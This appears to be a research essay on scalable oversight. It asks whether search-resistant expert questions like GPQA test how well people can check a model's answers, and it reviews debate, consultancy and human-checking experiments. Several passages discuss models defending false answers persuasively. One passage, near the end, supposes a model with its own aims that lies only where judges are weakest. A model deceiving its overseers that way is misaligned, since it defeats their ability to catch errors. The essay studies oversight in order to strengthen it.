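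## Do these questions pose the difficulty that oversight must handle?

GPQA's non-experts had to pick an answer without anyone arguing for it. An overseer usually gets an answer with a supporting argument and has to decide whether to accept it. Oversight therefore depends on how well people can check an answer, which search resistance doesn't measure because it tracks how often they fail to produce one.

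### Producing an answer and checking one

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but once someone suggests 83 and 97, anyone can confirm the answer in a minute. Some search-resistant science questions may also be hard to answer but easy to check. A person who would never have thought of the right reaction mechanism may still see that it fits when a chemist explains it.

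Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one, because a checker has to find the fault in someone else's approach, while a solver needs only one approach that works. *Confirmation bias* cites a finding by Sinha and colleagues that language models often fail to refute subtly wrong programs, even for problems they can solve from scratch.

A filter that keeps questions non-experts fail will keep both questions whose answers they could recognize after reading proposed solutions and questions whose answers they still couldn't. Suppose non-experts can only guess between two answers on every question in a set, so they score 50% unaided. If they can recognize the right answer to 80% of the questions after reading a solution for each side, and guess on the rest, they will score 80 + 20/2 = 90%. A debate could then add at most 10 points to that score, although the unaided score suggests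 room for 50. If they can recognize the right answer to only 10% of the questions, they will score 55%, and a debate could add up to 45 points.

How easy checking is depends partly on whether a small check can expose an error anywhere in the argument. Zhang and colleagues, who model a person questioning an AI as an interactive proof, put this in numbers. Suppose that a correctly performed check misses a false claim with probability at most *q*, that the person performs each check correctly with probability at least *c*, and that an honest model supplies what the check needs with probability at least *a*. If the person accepts a claim only when it passes all *n* checks, then

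chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (*ac*)ⁿ.

One example from Zhang and colleagues is a claimed product of two matrices. The checker multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes much less arithmetic than redoing the product. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. With five such checks and the human error rates they assume, a wrong product passes at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% if the checker redoes the whole multiplication once.

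Random checks can easily miss a single error. If a conference timetable breaks one of 100 requirements, a random check has a 1% chance of landing on the broken one. A reviewer who performs 90% of checks correctly needs more than 300 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting the faulty timetable to 5%. A faulty chemistry derivation poses a similar problem, since one step may be wrong and all the others sound. A non-expert may also check the faulty step and not recognize the fault.

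### A direct test of checking

An experimenter can measure how well non-experts check solutions. Non-experts with a browser see a question with a correct solution and a plausible wrong one, in random order and of similar length, and pick the one they think is right. A control group sees the same two answers without the solutions. If the control group scores 50% and the group with solutions scores 85%, the solutions largely remove the difficulty. If both score 50%, the questions are hard to check as well as hard to answer. A score well below 50% in the group with solutions would mean that the wrong solutions are more convincing than the correct ones.

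Recchia and colleagues prepared pairs of correct and deceptive solutions for 191 of GPQA's Diamond questions, and these pairs would suit this test. The experts rewrote or modified 165 of the 198 draft deceptive solutions and accepted the other 33. The answer options were changed in 19 questions, mainly because the experts found that no existing wrong option allowed a good deceptive argument.

The experts also marked the first faulty step, so an experimenter can ask people to identify the error as well as the better solution. Someone who rejects a wrong solution for a bad reason may have been lucky. Of the models Recchia and colleagues tested on this material, GPT-4o was about as good as the others at telling right solutions from wrong ones but much worse at identifying the error. Where the first error occurs is partly a matter of opinion, though. A model that was given both solutions, labelled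 as right and wrong, agreed with the experts about the error only 74% of the time.

No published study appears to have run this test with people on GPQA or a similar set. With two judgments per question in each group, the test would need 764 judgments and cost about $25,500, at 20 minutes per judgment and $100 an hour. That many judgments would be roughly enough to detect a ten-point difference.

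### What happens when people check a model's answer

Some studies come close to posing this difficulty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people without specialist knowledge saw a model's answer and explanation before answering a multiple-choice question. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people questioned a model for about seven minutes per question. In the second, 106 freelancers read a model's argument for one of two answers and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Recchia and colleagues had doctors judge a model's long answers, most of them wrong, to medical exam questions.

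The table compares the checkers' accuracy with that of a rule that requires no checking.

| Study | Model checked | Checkers' accuracy | Accuracy of a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* | GPT-3.5 | 51% | 52% (accept every answer) |
| *Confirmation bias*, first experiment | GPT-3.5 | 71% | 75% (accept every answer) |
| *Confirmation bias*, second experiment, without research guidelines | GPT-4 | 74% | 75% (accept every answer) |
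| Recchia and colleagues | GPT-4 | 58% | 72% (reject every answer) |

None of the checkers beat the fixed rule of accepting every answer, but they may still have learned something, because that rule never catches an error. The doctors accepted 92% of the right answers and rejected 44% of the wrong ones. If they judged a right and a wrong answer separately and guessed whenever they accepted or rejected both, they would pick the right one (92 + 44)/2 = 68% of the time. That is better than chance, but these were trained doctors who typically spent about half an hour on each question. Some of their mistakes may reflect differences in medical practice, since most of them practised in Britain and the questions came from American exams.

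The first experiment in *Confirmation bias* allows the same calculation. Each participant had one question on which the model had been wrong when asked directly, and 72 of the 192 participants still answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had changed its answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from its replies. Participants answered correctly about 82% of the time when the model had been right and 37.5% when it had been wrong. They averaged 60%, up from 55% before talking to the model.

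The second experiment is the most useful here, because ten other people answered the same questions with web search alone. They averaged 73%, so the model's arguments added almost nothing. With two options, 73% is the score expected from knowing 46% of the answers and guessing the rest, so the questions were not very resistant to search. The people who saw the model's answers had much more uniform scores than the ten who did not, as we would expect if most of them deferred to it. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106.

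Online research made the freelancers more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, which some of them received, did not prevent this. They seem to have taken any confirmed detail as support for the conclusion, and an argument with nine true steps and one false one contains many details that can be confirmed.

*Confirmation bias* also re-examined the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a model's help scored 75.4% on MMLU. People who asked the model more than one thing did worse than those who asked once or not at all. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the same pattern could appear if people answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Their unaided score of 57.2%, corrected for guessing, implies that they knew about 43% of the answers. If the model was right on 57%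 of the others, this strategy would give 43 + (0.57 × 57) ≈ 75% without anyone checking the model's answers. It would no longer improve on the model's own answers if the model knew everything the person did.

### Debate and consultancy on different questions

If people check poorly on their own, an opponent who points out the error might help. The results depend heavily on the questions and the judge.

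When Kenton and colleagues used weaker models as judges, debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, on every task, including GPQA. This kind of consultancy is easy to beat, because the judge hears only one side, which is wrong half the time. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate had no consistent advantage over the judge answering alone. Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate but acknowledged that strong evidence for it would have required a clear gain over the judge's own answers.

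Zhang and colleagues had one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, question a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers to two expert question sets. The table shows how often Sonnet kept its first answer and Haiku accepted it.

| Set | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple-choice questions | 25% | 32% |

The same judge could tell right answers from wrong ones on Diamond but not on the harder set, though flawed answer keys could account for some of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend wrong answers on Diamond, Haiku accepted 12 of 198. It accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told that its judge was a smaller model, a difference that could be due to chance. These low rates don't show that a person would reject the same arguments, because Haiku could probably have answered many of the questions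 without Sonnet, and it also did not accept a third of Sonnet's right answers.

To test human judges, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

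The gain from debate is statistically significant, and the debate clearly moved judges away from false beliefs, but the experiment can't rule out that they ended up no better than chance. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief about the technology, which helps explain why the judges as a group started below chance. If the debate had only made them abandon that belief and guess at random, their score would have risen to 50%, and that rise alone would account for more than half of the gain. Of the 92 judges, 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right after it, so the 95% interval for the final score runs from about 47% to 67%.

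Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled several people's votes and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence also gave some indication of accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample.

Models gained less from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and three other commercial models changed by three points or less. All five scored between 84% and 93% before the debates, so they could already answer most of the questions and were poor substitutes for a judge who can't. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold false beliefs, but a model that still expresses the false belief after a debate may only be following its instructions.

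Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a program can check whether an answer is right. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. In three of five model pairings, adding a critic's comments raised the judge's macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the proposer. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. With a simpler prompt, one of the three gains fell to seven points.

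In the successful pairings, but not the unsuccessful ones, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge's verdicts included its own check in 67–82% of reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Further rounds of argument added nothing to the critic's first statement. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and each pairing met both conditions or neither, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

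When a person judges an expert question, a strong model would usually satisfy the first condition because it knows much more than the judge. The second condition is doubtful. A programmer can run a critic's counterexample, but someone who doesn't know chemistry may have no way to test the claim that a reagent attacks the wrong carbon atom. Expert questions are therefore a harder test of debate than code is, and a more informative one if the aim is to supervise models on science.

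### The case for expert questions

The main argument for sets like GPQA is that judges really do not know the answers. Engels and colleagues found that judges' success in debates rose with the judges' general ability and did not fall as the debaters became stronger. But the abler judges may simply have known more of the answers, since the questions came from sets such as TruthfulQA and, as *Confirmation bias* points out, their difficulty stayed the same throughout. That explanation would be much less likely with search-resistant questions and human judges. Critics can reply that judges' ignorance may disappear once they see a solution, and nobody knows how often that happens without the direct test.

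An objective answer key is also necessary to tell persuasion from truth. Even with a key, plain accuracy can mislead, since a judge who always accepted GPT-6 Astra's answers on Diamond would now score 96%. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose comparing how far the judge believes the model when it argues for the true answer and when it argues for the false one:

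agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge assigns to the true answer after the model argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge assigns to the false answer after the model argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero. In a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems, debate did best by this measure, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide alone.

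Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that protocols may work well in such experiments only because the domain has known correct answers. But an experimenter can't count how often judges accept false answers without knowing which answers are false. A protocol that succeeds on questions with known answers may not succeed on disputes without them, but one that fails even on these questions gives little reason for confidence elsewhere.

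Experiments with short questions are also cheaper to repeat. An experiment that can detect a rise from 50% to 60% costs about $25,700 if each judgment takes 20 minutes, but would cost about $616,000 if each judgment took an eight-hour day of reviewing a research project. Researchers who want to compare several protocols, or repeat a test with each new model, can afford only experiments with short questions.

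### The case against them

A GPQA answer is one of four options, while a real overseer may have to review a software project or a month of research, where a model has many more places to hide an error. Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if each model in a chain vetted a stronger one. For the same overall gap in ability, the estimate was 51.7% for debate but 10.0% for finding a backdoor, or hidden harmful behaviour, in a program. The two games have different rules and baselines, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that success in a debate is weak evidence of success in reviewing code.

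Supporters can answer that the judge inspects the solution as well as the option it leads to, and that the experimenter can make the solution as long as they like. Failure on short solutions is also better evidence about long ones than success is. People who can't find the error in a ten-step derivation are unlikely to find it in a thousand-step one, but finding it in the short derivation doesn't show that they could find it in the long one.

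Exam questions also have one agreed answer, unlike much of what people will ask capable models, such as which research direction to fund or whether a safety plan is good enough. Even when a question has a definite answer, experts may find it hard to put into words how they know it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of debating which word most likely comes next in a document. A model may predict the word well from countless small cues but be unable to explain them. If another word is easier to defend, the debate would reward that word over the accurate one. GPQA's question writers had to explain their answers, so the set contains few questions of this kind.

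Supporters reply that complicated judgments often rest on smaller factual ones. A funder who can't tell whether a proposal misstates a result can't judge how promising the proposal is. This argument justifies using expert questions for part of the problem, but it doesn't cover disagreements that would remain after everyone accepted the facts.

A more serious objection is that a model with its own aims could choose when to lie. In most of these experiments, someone instructs a model to defend a falsehood, or an expert invents one. Suppose judges fall for the wrong answer 90% of the time on one question in ten, and 10% of the time on the rest. In an experiment that assigns wrong answers to every question, judges will be fooled 18% of the time. But a model that lies only on the tenth of questions where judges do worst will fool them 90% of the time it lies.

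Instructed lies are still useful for measuring whether a judge can resist a capable advocate. Experimenters can also use a model's own mistakes, as Elasky and colleagues did with programs and Recchia and colleagues did with medical answers, but these mistakes aren't deliberate deception either. An experimenter could get closer to the feared case by rewarding a model for convincing judges and letting it choose which questions to answer falsely. This would need a measure of persuasiveness for each question, which existing sets don't provide.

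Another problem with assigning sides in a debate is that the judge usually doesn't know which answer the model would have given if asked, while a real overseer often does. *Confirmation bias* warns that this knowledge can sway judges before any debate begins. Experimenters can test this without new questions by telling half the judges which answer the model prefers and how often the model is right.

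### What a better set would record

Most of these arguments depend on facts about individual questions that nobody has recorded. A question set for oversight research could include the following for each question.

| What to record | How to measure it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Score without help | Non-experts with web access choose between the key and a wrong answer | Shows what judges can find for themselves |
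| Checkability | Other non-experts make the same choice with both solutions in hand | Shows how much is left for a protocol to add |
| Acceptance of each solution alone | Separate groups see only the right or only the wrong solution | Reveals judges who accept everything |
| Persuasiveness of the best wrong answer | Non-experts read one of several wrong solutions | Allows tests on the questions where lying works best |
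| First error in each wrong solution | Two experts mark it independently | Shows whether judges reject a solution for the right reason |
| Origin of each wrong solution | The builder notes whether it is a model's own mistake, an instructed lie or an expert's invention | Lets researchers compare natural and invented errors |
| Way to settle a dispute | An expert names a source, a calculation or a program, if there is one | Separates items that a judge can test from those that need trust |

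Measures of persuasiveness are subject to the same selection effect as scores on filtered questions. If five wrong solutions would each fool 40% of people and ten people read each one, the most successful will on average appear to fool about 58%. Builders therefore need to test the chosen solution on new readers. They should also record which model wrote it and when, since a later model may write a more persuasive one.

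These measurements would take many hours of human work, so builders may want models to do part of the checking. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tests such substitutes by measuring how closely their ratings agree with people's. In the study, 19 undergraduates rated a model's answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems, sometimes seeing only the answer and sometimes a justification as well, and three small models rated the same answers. For expert questions, a substitute would have to accept the same wrong solutions that people accept, because a model that already knows the subject will make a question look easier to check than it is for a person who doesn't.
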